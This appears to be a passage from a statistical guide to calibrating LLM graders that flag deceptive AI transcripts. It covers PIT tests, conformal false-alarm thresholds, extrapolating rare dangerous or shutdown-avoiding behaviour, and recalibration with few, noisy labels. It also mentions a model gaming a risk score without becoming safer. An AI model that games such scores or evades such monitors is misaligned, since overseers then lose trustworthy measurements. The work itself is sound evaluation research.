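With thirty outcomes, the choice of formula hardly matters compared with this noise. The formulas in the earlier table differ by at most 0.016 at the first rank, where the interval is 0.115 wide, and by less than 0.001 at rank 15, where the interval is 0.34 wide.

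An overconfident grader's predicted distributions are too narrow, so too many outcomes fall in their tails. The PIT values pile up near 0 and 1, making their histogram U-shaped. In the sorted plot, the points fall below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. If the true spread is twice the predicted one, the eighth-smallest of thirty PIT values will typically be about 0.10 instead of 0.26. An underconfident grader produces the reverse pattern, with PIT values bunched in the middle and a hump-shaped histogram. If the grader's predictions are simply too low, most PIT values are high and the whole line of points lies above the diagonal.

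Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir warn against checking calibration only on cases selected by their outcome. A researcher can check separately the transcripts for which the grader forecast high severity, but not those that turned out to be severe. Even a perfect forecaster's PIT values would be too high among the severe transcripts, because they were selected for their high outcomes.

### Testing for uniformity

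Each Beta interval accounts for chance variation only at its own rank, like the consistency bars in an earlier section. The smallest and largest of thirty values are almost independent, so even a calibrated grader has nearly a 10% chance that at least one of those two points falls outside its interval. Including the ranks in between raises the chance of seeing a point outside its interval.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test covers all ranks at once. Its statistic is the largest gap between u and the share of PIT values at or below u:

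D = the largest value, over all i, of i/n − U₍ᵢ₎ and U₍ᵢ₎ − (i − 1)/n.

The statistic D does not use a plotting-position formula. With thirty cases, a calibrated grader's D exceeds 0.24 only 5% of the time, so a larger D is significant at the 5% level.

That limit is high compared with the gaps that overconfidence produces. Normal forecasts with half the correct standard deviation are seriously overconfident, yet their largest gap would be only 0.16 even with unlimited data. With thirty cases, the test can reject calibration only if chance widens that gap by half.

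A test of spread does much better. It converts each PIT value into a normal score, z, which is the point on a standard normal distribution with that cumulative probability. For a calibrated grader, the sum of the squared scores follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. With n = 30, the sum exceeds 43.8 only 5% of the time. If the stated standard deviations are half what they should be, the sum averages 120 and exceeds 43.8 more than 99.9% of the time. If they are only 20% too small, it exceeds 43.8 57% of the time.

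A few extreme cases or an error in the mean will also raise the sum. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, point out that different measures of spread can lead to different conclusions about the same forecasts. They construct a distribution of PIT values whose variance is exactly 1/12, as it is for uniform values, but whose normal scores have a variance of 1.92 instead of 1. The spread is correct by the first measure, but the forecasts are overconfident by the second. The plot shows whether a large sum comes from the general pattern or from one bad forecast.

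Thirty severity scores can reveal overconfidence this clearly because each shows how far off a forecast was, whereas a yes-or-no outcome shows only which side of a threshold the case fell on. The severity forecast also implies a yes-or-no probability. With a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, it gives a 16% chance of a severity of 7 or more. If experts can rate severity reliably, an evaluator may learn more by asking for those ratings than by asking whether the behaviour is present.

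### Why this fails for yes-or-no outcomes

A PIT value is uniform only if the outcome is continuous. Suppose a grader gives deception a probability of 0.9. Its cumulative forecast is 0.1 at "not deceptive" and 1 at "deceptive", so the PIT could take only those two values. For outcomes like these, Strähl and Ziegel use a randomised version:

PIT = F(y−) + V × [F(y) − F(y−)],

where F(y−) is the forecast probability of a result below y, F(y) is the probability of y or below, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. A transcript rated at 0.9 gets a random value between 0.1 and 1 if it is deceptive, and between 0 and 0.1 if it is not.

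These values are uniform for a calibrated grader, but much of their variation now comes from V, so two researchers with the same forty transcripts would get different plots. The signal is also very weak. Averaged over the random draws, the distribution for the forty transcripts differs from uniformity by at most 0.05, well below the Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit of 0.21 for forty cases, whereas Spiegelhalter's test gave a p-value of 0.02 on the same data. With unlimited data, the randomised values would reveal any miscalibration, but with forty outcomes a researcher should use tests designed for yes-or-no outcomes.

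Severity scores in whole numbers from 1 to 10 are a milder case of the same problem. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir added uniform random noise to smooth wind gusts recorded in whole metres per second. This does little harm when the steps are small compared with the forecast's spread.

### A threshold from thirty safe transcripts

Ranked scores have a more direct use for graders that give yes-or-no probabilities or arbitrary scores. Suppose experts have confirmed that thirty transcripts are safe, and the team flags every new transcript that scores higher than all thirty. By Makkonen's argument, a new safe transcript is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the order, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/31, or 3.2%. New safe transcripts must come from the same source as the thirty, but the scores need not be calibrated or even be probabilities. If scores can tie, the false-alarm rate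 is 3.2% or lower.

This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn ranks into error guarantees. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, give the general form as a p-value for each new transcript:

p = (1 + number of safe transcripts that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

With thirty safe transcripts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, and it belongs to every new transcript that scores above them all.

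The 3.2% is an average over many teams that each collect their own thirty transcripts. A single team has one threshold, and its false-alarm rate follows the Beta(1, 30) distribution. The 95% interval is the same as for the first plotting position, 0.1% to 11.6%. A team that screens 1,000 safe transcripts should expect about 32 false alarms, but a long-run average anywhere from 1 to 116 per thousand would be unsurprising. The rate exceeds 5% for 21% of teams. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual guarantee for this reason and propose one that describes the performance of a single predictor.

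For the highest-score rule, such a guarantee is easy to calculate. The false-alarm rate exceeds r only if all n safe transcripts score in the lowest 1 − r share of the population, which has probability (1 − r)^n. With 30 safe transcripts, a team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 9.5%. To be 95% confident that it is below 5%, the team needs 59 safe transcripts.

The limits are more severe for a team that wants to control the share of false alarms among the transcripts it flags. Deng and Fu study the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a common way to do this. If a team screens 100 transcripts and wants false alarms to average at most 5% of those flagged, the procedure flags nothing unless at least 65 transcripts score above all thirty safe ones. To flag a single transcript, the team would need 1,999 safe examples. Adding random numbers to smooth the p-values makes some detections possible,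 but Deng and Fu conclude that this generally cannot replace a larger sample, because the uncertainty about the safe scores remains.

The false-alarm rate also doesn't measure how much deception the threshold catches. Three of the honest transcripts in our set of forty have a rating of 0.9, the highest the grader gives, so a threshold above the highest safe score would flag no transcripts. The team could instead use the second-highest of thirty safe scores, which raises the expected false-alarm rate to 6.5% (95% interval 0.8% to 17.2%). The team needs confirmed examples of deception to measure how much more the lower threshold catches.

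### Extrapolating to behaviour nobody has seen

A threshold stays within the range of the observed scores, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses ranked scores to go beyond that range. A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then deploy it to answer billions. Even if no test query produces dangerous instructions, the worst query in deployment may.

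The method relies on the fact that a query has a probability of eliciting the behaviour even if it has not done so yet. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability, p. In most of their experiments they calculated it from the model's token probabilities for a specific harmful output, so they needed no human labels. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that in the upper tail the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

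ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, using each score's rank to estimate the share of scores above it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the fitted line gives the one-in-100 query a score of −2.0, which is an elicitation probability of 0.06%, and the one-in-1,000 query a score of −1.5, which is 1.1%. Each factor of ten adds 0.5 to the score, so the one-in-100,000 query has a score of −0.5 and an elicitation probability of 19%. The fit would thus predict a serious risk at larger scale even if none of the 1,000 queries tested had elicited the behavior.

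Noise at the first rank matters far more here than in a PIT plot because the line magnifies it. The top score among 1,000 queries has a plotting position of about one in 1,000, but its 95% interval runs from one in 270 to one in 40,000.

### The choice of formula matters again

Jones and colleagues do not state which plotting positions they use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from the plotted points that Jones and colleagues used i/(m+1), where m is the number of test queries, and show that this choice tends to make the forecasts too high.

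This happens because the share of queries above the top score is 1/(m+1) on average, but the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. With 1,000 test queries, the top score's average position on the −ln(share) scale is 7.49, but the formula puts it at 6.91. For the tenth score the two numbers are 4.66 and 4.61, a much smaller error. The formula therefore squeezes the highest points together horizontally, which makes the line through them too steep. Gringorten's formula, designed for Gumbel distributions, puts the two points at 7.49 and 4.65, and Schwarzer and Niekum find that it leaves only a small bias, in either direction. Those who fit the formula to the purpose have the stronger argument here. Makkonen's i/(n+1) is still the correct probability for the next query, but it is a poor choice for plotting points when the line through them will be extrapolated on a logarithmic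 scale.

### How good are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method with Claude models from 2024. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared them with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude and were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the 1.7 average and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

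In forecasts for 10,000 queries, the method's average error fell from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000. With 100, it was no better than the simpler method, which had an error of 2.10.

A second set of tests used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The method forecast the highest probability of the bad answer across 10,000 to 90,000 system prompts. Its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. On the harder questions, where no prompt in the test set had raised the probability above one half, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

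An unbiased forecast would be too low half the time. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time on the dangerous topics. This is consistent with the upward bias from the plotting positions, but a tail that bends away from the straight line could have the same effect. For safety, forecasting too high is better than forecasting too low. The method gives a single number without a distribution, so PIT values can't be calculated. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

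Their test and deployment queries came from the same source, and later work shows that this matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions (2026)* reports reliable predictions of the worst query's risk from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries, but the other 70% is only 2.3 times as large, so the test involved little extrapolation. Schwarzer and Niekum used real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which came from two families and had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

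They explain this with two features of the data that can outweigh the upward bias. The tail may be heavier than the straight line assumes, or deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. No formula or fitting method can help if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead, fine-tuning it so that its highest scores follow the line. In a game where a model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They caution that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer, and suggest checking it with measurements not used in training.

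The method is not suited to a few dozen scores, because the ten highest of forty are a quarter of the sample and a line fitted to them mostly describes ordinary cases. Unlike labels, elicitation probabilities are easy to collect by the thousand when a developer can read them from token probabilities. If a developer uses a grader's scores instead, any miscalibration near 0 or 1 affects the fitted line, and forty labels provide very little information about calibration there.

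## Can a grader be recalibrated with so few labels?

A researcher who suspects that a grader is overconfident may want to recalibrate it, which means using the labelled transcripts to fit a function that turns each stated probability into a better one. The grader itself does not change. Its ranking of the transcripts also stays the same if the function always rises with the stated probability, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Recalibrating the grader in our example with such a function could therefore make its 0.9 more accurate, but its AUROC would still be 0.70.

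The main choice is how flexible the function should be. A more flexible function can correct more kinds of error, but it has more parameters to fit to the same forty labels.

### A shift, a temperature, or both

The simplest correction adds a constant to the log odds of every rating:

log odds of corrected probability = a + log odds of p.

This shift has one parameter to estimate, a. For the forty transcripts, the best value is a = −0.16, which makes the corrected probabilities add up to the observed 18 positives. It turns 0.9 into 0.88. The change is small because the shift mainly corrects the average, which was already nearly right.

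Temperature scaling also learns one quantity, the temperature T:

log odds of corrected probability = (log odds of p) / T.

A temperature above 1 moves ratings towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Here T is about 2.05, which turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.1 into 0.25. A rating of 0.5 never changes, so temperature scaling suits an overconfident grader but not one whose ratings are all too high.

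Platt scaling estimates two quantities, the intercept a and the slope b of the line that Cox's test fits (a + b × log odds of p), and uses that line as the correction. With the slope of 0.48 found earlier, a stated 0.9 becomes about 0.71. The direction of this correction is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. If we keep the intercept fixed at −0.17, the ends of the slope's 95% interval, 0.05 and 0.92, turn 0.9 into 0.48 and 0.86. Allowing for uncertainty in the intercept too widens the range to 0.43–0.89.

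Platt's original method, from 1999, has an extra safeguard for small samples. It fits the line to softened outcomes instead of 1 and 0. With N₊ positives and N₋ negatives, the targets are

(N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for a positive and 1 / (N₋ + 2) for a negative,

which here are 0.95 and 0.04. Without them, the slope is infinite whenever every positive has a higher rating than every negative, as with Cox's test, and every corrected probability becomes 0 or 1. Good graders run into this often. Suppose a calibrated grader gives ten transcripts each of the ratings 0.02, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.98. There is a 24% chance that all forty verdicts will be right, and ordinary logistic regression would then turn both 0.95 and 0.98 into 1. With the softened targets, they become about 0.93 and 0.97. *DIAL* (2026), which fits models of human preference to comparisons between responses, reports that a fit to human labels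 alone often has no finite solution when there are few of them.

The softened targets pull the corrected probabilities towards the middle of the scale rather than towards the grader's own ratings. In our example, they lower the slope to 0.43 and turn 0.9 into 0.69. They prevent absurdly extreme probabilities, but the correction can still be too large.

### Isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction

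Isotonic regression, the method behind the CORP diagram, can fit a separate value for every distinct rating. For the forty transcripts, it returns the four observed frequencies, so 0.9 becomes 0.7. If every transcript had its own rating, it could fit up to forty values.

Venn-Abers prediction, a method by Vovk and Petej, uses isotonic regression but returns two probabilities for each new transcript:

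1. Add the new transcript to the labelled ones as if it were a negative, run isotonic regression, and read off its corrected probability.
2. Do the same as if it were a positive.

For a new transcript rated 0.9, the first fit has 7 positives in 11 and the second has 8 in 11, which gives probabilities of 0.64 and 0.73. One of the two fits must have used the true outcome, and its probability is calibrated on average over possible samples, at any sample size. This holds because isotonic regression gives each group of pooled transcripts its observed frequency and, given all 41 transcripts with their true outcomes, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. The guarantee requires that the new transcript come from the same source as the others.

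Nobody knows which of the two fits used the true outcome. This hardly matters when the two probabilities are close together, but when they are far apart, the labels provide little information about transcripts with that rating. Suppose the grader rates a new transcript at 0.97, higher than any rating in the labelled set. Fitting it as a positive puts it in a group of its own with a frequency of 1, while fitting it as a negative adds it to the group at 0.9, which then has 7 positives in 11. The two probabilities are therefore 0.64 and 1.

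When an application needs a single number, a common choice is p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), where p₀ comes from the first fit and p₁ from the second. This gives 0.67 for the transcript rated 0.9.

The gap shows how much one more label could change the estimate. It is not a confidence interval, and it can be narrow while the true rate remains very uncertain. For a rating of 0.9 the gap is 0.09, whereas the exact confidence interval for 7 of 10 runs from 35% to 93%.

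| Correction | 0.1 becomes | 0.3 becomes | 0.6 becomes | 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Platt scaling | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Platt scaling, softened targets | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.18 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.64 to 0.73 |

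### Checking the corrected grader

After Platt scaling without softened targets, a calibration test on the same forty labels will always give an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1, because the method chooses the line that makes this true. After isotonic regression, the ECE on the same labels is zero if each corrected value has its own bin. These results are not evidence that the correction will work on new transcripts.

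When there are too few labels to set some aside, researchers usually use cross-validation. In its leave-one-out form, they fit the correction to 39 transcripts, apply it to the remaining one, and repeat until each transcript has been left out once. The table compares the two ways of scoring the corrected grader.

| Correction | Quantities learned | Brier score on the same labels | Brier score on left-out labels |
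|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Shift | 1 | 0.232 | 0.245 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.217 | 0.227 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| Isotonic regression | up to 4 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

On left-out labels, only temperature scaling beats the uncorrected grader, and isotonic regression is the worst of the five. Every correction looks like an improvement when it is tested on the labels used to fit it, and isotonic regression looks best.

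Its advantage is about 0.005, with a standard error of roughly 0.015, so even this result could easily be chance. Cross-validation avoids scoring a correction on the same labels used to fit it, but it adds no information beyond the forty outcomes. If a researcher tries several corrections and reports the one with the best cross-validated score, that score will still be partly due to luck.

A rough calculation shows how much recalibration could help or hurt. If the grader is already calibrated, any correction can only make it worse. Temperature scaling would raise its expected Brier score on new transcripts by about 0.003 and Platt scaling by about 0.007. If the true rates are instead the observed frequencies, the uncorrected grader's score is 0.0175 above the best possible score for these ratings. Temperature scaling would reduce that excess to about 0.007 and Platt scaling to about 0.011.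 Using each rating's observed frequency, without pooling any groups, would increase it to about 0.022, even though this method could learn the true rates perfectly with enough data. Temperature scaling is therefore a reasonable bet for a grader that looks overconfident, because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

Corrected scores should also predict outcomes better than a constant does. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judge scores with workers' own ratings in a study of AI in occupations. In every set-up with nearly complete data, isotonic regression with five-fold cross-validation reduced the average error of the scores to 0.003 or less. But for the probability that a worker would accept the output, a constant fitted in the same way, without the judge's scores, had about as small an overall error as the corrected scores. An evaluator who only checks whether the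 corrected average is right can therefore approve a grader that contributes nothing.

The same study shows that a correction for one purpose may fail for another. Correcting the average scores still left the share of outputs above the acceptance threshold wrong by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Correcting the acceptance probabilities directly reduced the overall error to 0.1 points or less.

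### Starting from "no correction"

Shrinkage limits how far a few labels can move the grader's ratings. In a Bayesian version, the researcher starts with a prior for the slope centred on 1, the value that means no correction. The fitted slope is a compromise between the prior and the data.

The width of the prior determines how much the labels affect the correction. For temperature scaling, using a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.25 means assuming that the slope is probably between 0.5 and 1.5. Combined with the forty transcripts, this prior gives a slope of 0.73 and corrects a stated probability of 0.9 to 0.83, about halfway between 0.9 and the 0.75 obtained without a prior. With a standard deviation of 2, the slope is 0.49 and 0.9 becomes 0.75, so the prior has almost no effect.

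*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) uses a prior with a standard deviation of 2 in a linear correction of scores from 1 to 5. A prior this wide avoids seeming to impose an opinion, but it provides very little protection with forty labels and a yes-or-no outcome.

Partial pooling replaces the opinion with evidence from related cases. Suppose a team has already checked the same grader on several other behaviours, and the slopes averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.15 between behaviours. The deception labels give a slope of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.22. The weight on the new estimate is

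(spread between behaviours)² / [(spread between behaviours)² + (standard error)²],

or 0.32, so the pooled slope is 0.63 and a stated 0.9 becomes about 0.80. As labels for deception accumulate, the standard error falls and the weight moves towards 1. Teams can pool across graders in the same way.

Partial pooling depends on knowing the spread between behaviours, which is hard to estimate from three or four behaviours. It also assumes that the new behaviour resembles the old ones, which may not be true of deception. Morandi's claim that partial pooling makes a rubric with only five labels usable is plausible, but his experiments do not test it because they use a single rubric.

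Other judges can also provide the starting point. One version of the method in *DIAL* anchors the human labels to the consensus of 21 LLM judges, and remained accurate with few human labels. With fewer judgements from a panel of five, the consensus became noisy and this version got worse. Another version, which let the human labels revise the consensus, held up better. Anchoring to other judges is risky when they make the same mistake, because the prior then pulls the correction towards it.

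Borrowing data from other tasks does not remove the need for labels on the behaviour in question. Afrin and Shihab prove that labels from one task plus unlabelled scores from another cannot guarantee calibration on the second. They construct two possible versions of the second task that look identical without labels, and show that any procedure must have a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one of them.

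### Matching quantiles

Many judges give scores instead of probabilities, and the aim is then to predict the score a human would give. Quantile matching maps each judge score to the human score of equal rank. If 30% of the judge's scores are 7 or lower and 30% of the human scores are 4 or lower, a 7 becomes a 4. As a formula,

corrected score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(judge score)),

where F_J(x) is the share of judge scores at or below x, and F_H⁻¹ finds the human score with a given share at or below it.

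With a small sample, the researcher has to choose how to estimate these shares, for example with one of the plotting positions from the previous section. They also need a rule for new scores outside the range of the labelled ones. If the highest of thirty judge scores is 8, they can't tell from the sample what value a 9 should map to.

The weakness of quantile matching is that it ignores which judge and human scores belong to the same transcript. Suppose a judge scores forty transcripts for severity, giving twenty a 2 and twenty a 4, and experts also give twenty a 2 and twenty a 4. The two distributions are identical, so quantile matching changes nothing. But suppose the experts gave a 4 to only ten of the transcripts that the judge scored 4, and a 2 to the other ten. The average expert score is then 3 for both the judge's 4s and the judge's 2s, so the judge's scores contain no information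 about severity. The distributions would also match if the judge gave a 2 to every transcript the experts scored 4, and a 4 to every transcript they scored 2.

Morandi also criticizes quantile matching for ignoring how judge and human scores are paired. This makes the corrected scores too spread out. If judge and human scores are roughly normal with a correlation of r, a transcript one standard deviation above the judge's average will on average be only r standard deviations above the human average, but quantile matching places it a full standard deviation above. He also says the method could turn a high judge score into a low corrected score and a low one into a high one, but it can't, because the map never decreases.

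Quantile matching is of little use for yes-or-no outcomes because the human scores are all 0 or 1. It would label the highest-rated 45% of our transcripts deceptive and the rest honest, without giving any probabilities.

### A comparison of seventeen methods

In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) made the broadest comparison of these corrections for LLM judges. They used five data sets with human ratings from 1 to 5, covering summaries, conversations and other general writing tasks. The four main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. They fitted each method on up to 70% of the data and tested it on the remaining 30%. Their measures included the average distance between corrected and human scores, and the distance between the two distributions of scores, which ignores how individual scores are paired.

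| Method | Median error per item | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (implied by the reported gains) | about 0.77 | about 0.36 |
| Averaging the most similar labelled examples | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 0.41 |

Subasic and colleagues rank quantile matching first overall. Part of its lead comes from the second measure, which tests exactly what the method optimises. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling made the distributions of judge and human scores less alike, but calibrated scores should be less spread out than human scores when the judge is only moderately accurate. The median rank correlation between judge and human scores was 0.49 before and after correction. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, calibrated scores would be about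 half as spread out as human scores.

Quantile matching also had a lower error per item than isotonic regression, but its reported error appears to come from the best point in a long sequence of updates, chosen using the test data, whereas isotonic regression was fit only once. The ranking is also less settled than the conclusion suggests, because quantile matching has eleven wins out of fifteen in the text but seven in the table of results.

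For a team with few labels, the most useful finding is that going from 10% to 100% of the available labels reduced the error by only 4.3% for correction methods fitted once to a whole batch. This is encouraging, but 10% is already about 60 to 170 labels if the judgements are spread evenly over judges and rating criteria. The result shows that a thousand labels are not much better than a hundred, but it doesn't show how forty compare with a hundred.

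Subasic and colleagues also compared rules for when to stop collecting labels. Two rules stopped after exactly 100 or 200 labels, and five adaptive rules stopped when the error seemed to level off. Stopping at 200 gave an error 5% to 6% above the lowest error in the sequence, and stopping at 100 gave an error about 9% above it. The adaptive rules did worse at the median and sometimes failed badly. The least reliable one stopped far too early in some runs and never stopped in others. A team with forty labels has less than half the number that the 100-label rule requires.

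Quantile matching sometimes needed far fewer labels. On the summaries, it came within 5% of the average full-data error after about 1% of the available labels, or around a dozen. However, a noisy error can fall below a threshold by chance, and a team would need a large test set to know that it had fallen below.

No method reached that threshold on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own scoring instructions. This is a reason not to fit one correction to a mixture of behaviours. If a grader is too lenient about sycophancy and too strict about deception, a single correction will average the two errors. Partial pooling fits a separate correction for each behaviour, while still drawing on data from the other.

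### Studies with smaller budgets

Several studies have recalibrated judges with closer to forty labels. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 human labels with six judges, including GPT-4.1, on two data sets. Their method extends Platt scaling to ratings with several levels by learning one slope and a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring levels, so a five-level rating requires five parameters. Averaged over the judges, it improved on the raw ratings in accuracy, calibration error and log loss (a score like the Brier score that penalises confident mistakes more heavily). On BiGGen Bench, it also did clearly better than a standard logistic regression that ignored the order of the levels. The results are averages over ten random draws of labels, so a team with a single draw could do worse.

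Afrin and Shihab worked with even fewer labels. They had forty question-and-answer items in each of eight areas, such as mathematics and reading comprehension, and used 16 to fit a correction and 24 to test it. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the same area had a harm rate of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted on a different area. This suggests that a few labels from the right task are more useful than a correction fitted on another task. It does not show that temperature scaling is the better method, because the two corrections also used labels from different areas.

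These judges were also unusually easy to improve. Most were small open models, and the eight main ones had an average Brier score of 0.414 before correction, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. The grader in our example starts at 0.233, so correction can improve it much less, and a bad correction can do more harm.

In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map on up to 100 labels and reported that agreement with humans rose by an average of 142% across 29 tasks. The judges were older models (Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B). On one medical task, one or two examples per category were enough for a large gain, because the judges labelled as "non-serious" what a nurse labelled "not medical". A few labels can correct a consistent difference in vocabulary, but that is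 much easier than learning whether a score of 0.9 should be 0.8 or 0.7.

Other results are less favourable. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted linear corrections to human-rated items, repeating the fit over 500 random samples. With fewer than about forty items, the 95% interval for the result included zero, and the paper calls rescaling at that size unreliable. Showing the judge the same items as examples in its prompt worked better there. But such examples performed poorly in Maia Polo and colleagues' experiments and barely helped on average in van den Burg and colleagues' work, so they are not a dependable alternative.

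More complex corrections need more labels. Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *SAJA*, recommend 100 to 500 labels for a method that combines several scores from one judge. On summaries, correcting a single score with isotonic regression or Platt scaling reduced the typical error from 1.46 to 0.52, and combining several scores reduced it to 0.42. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, the combined method used 14 scores per pair. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, with a fifth of its labels and 0.82 with all of them. Correcting a single score gave an AUROC of 0.88.

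Morandi's experiment shows the same trade-off with a simulated judge and GPT-4 scores in place of human ones. With 100 labels, a linear correction matched the distribution of reference scores about twice as well as a neural network did, and their errors per item were about equal. With 1,500 labels, the network did better on both measures. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) finds that simple ways of combining judges often capture most of the useful signal on real benchmarks.

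*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) makes the strongest claim for calibrating with few labels. It combines the votes of dozens of judges and corrects the result with beta calibration, which fits three parameters and so can adjust high and low ratings differently. A penalty pulls all three towards no correction. The log loss fell sharply at around 30 labels, and on one benchmark it reached 0.016 when half of the 350 comparisons were used as labels. That figure is hard to believe. Before correction, the combined judges were wrong on 26% of these comparisons. Each wrong verdict has a log loss of at least 0.69, so an average of 0.016 would require an error rate of at most 2.3%. Adjusting the final probability with three parameters is unlikely to remove nine in ten mistakes. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the drop at 30 labels is not a good reason to trust a correction fitted to so few.

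## What if the labels are wrong, related or selected?

The tests and corrections so far assume that the labels are right, the transcripts are independent, and a transcript's outcome does not affect whether someone labels it. If any of these assumptions fails, a calibrated grader can look miscalibrated, and recalibrating it will make it worse.

### Wrong labels look like overconfidence

Suppose human labellers call one honest transcript in ten deceptive and one deceptive transcript in ten honest. If 90% of the transcripts with a certain rating are deceptive, the labellers will mark 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them as deceptive. If 10% are deceptive, they will mark 18%. These errors move the measured frequencies towards 50%, so a perfectly calibrated grader looks overconfident.

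Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give the general formula. Let a be the chance that a labeller marks an honest transcript as deceptive, and b the chance that they mark a deceptive one as deceptive. If the true rate at some rating is θ, then

share labelled deceptive = a + (b − a) × θ,

and solving for θ gives the correction

θ = (share labelled deceptive − a) / (b − a).

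The table applies both formulas to the forty transcripts, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

| Stated probability | Share labelled deceptive if the grader is calibrated | Share in the forty transcripts | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With labels like these, a calibrated grader would have a Cox slope of about 0.70 instead of 1, however many transcripts the team labelled. It would fail Spiegelhalter's test about 25% of the time, compared with 4% if the labels were perfect. If we run the test on our data using the second column in place of the stated probabilities, the p-value rises from 0.02 to about 0.3, so most of the evidence against the grader depends on the labels being right.

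If labellers miss a fifth of the deceptive transcripts but never accuse an honest one, all the ratings look too high. Transcripts correctly rated 0.9 will be labelled deceptive only 72% of the time, and those correctly rated 0.1 only 8% of the time. False accusations matter most when deception is rare. If a grader correctly rates transcripts at 0.01 and labellers err 10% of the time in both directions, they will label 10.8% of those transcripts deceptive, and more than nine in ten of those deceptive labels will be wrong.

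The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by b − a magnifies chance variation. If the true rate is 0.9 and labels have a 10% error rate in both directions, ten labels provide about as much information as four perfect ones. However, a researcher needs to know only how often labellers err, not which labels are wrong, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes about a similar correction for neural networks.

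The correction also assumes that, for a given true outcome, labellers are equally likely to make a mistake whatever rating the grader gave. This is unlikely to hold if labellers can see the rating, because their judgements may drift towards it and make the grader look better calibrated than it is. Teams should therefore hide the ratings from labellers.

### What a second labeller can recover

If two people label every transcript, their disagreements provide an estimate of the error rate. Suppose each errs with probability e in both directions, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is d = 2e(1 − e), and

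e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

With an error rate of 10%, the two labels would disagree on 18% of transcripts, or about seven of our forty. But seven disagreements in forty are compatible with a disagreement rate from 7% to 33% (the exact 95% interval), which implies an error rate from 4% to 21%. At those two error rates, transcripts with a calibrated score of 0.9 would have an observed rate of 0.87 or 0.73. Double labelling a few dozen transcripts therefore gives a rough estimate of label error, but does not support a precise correction.

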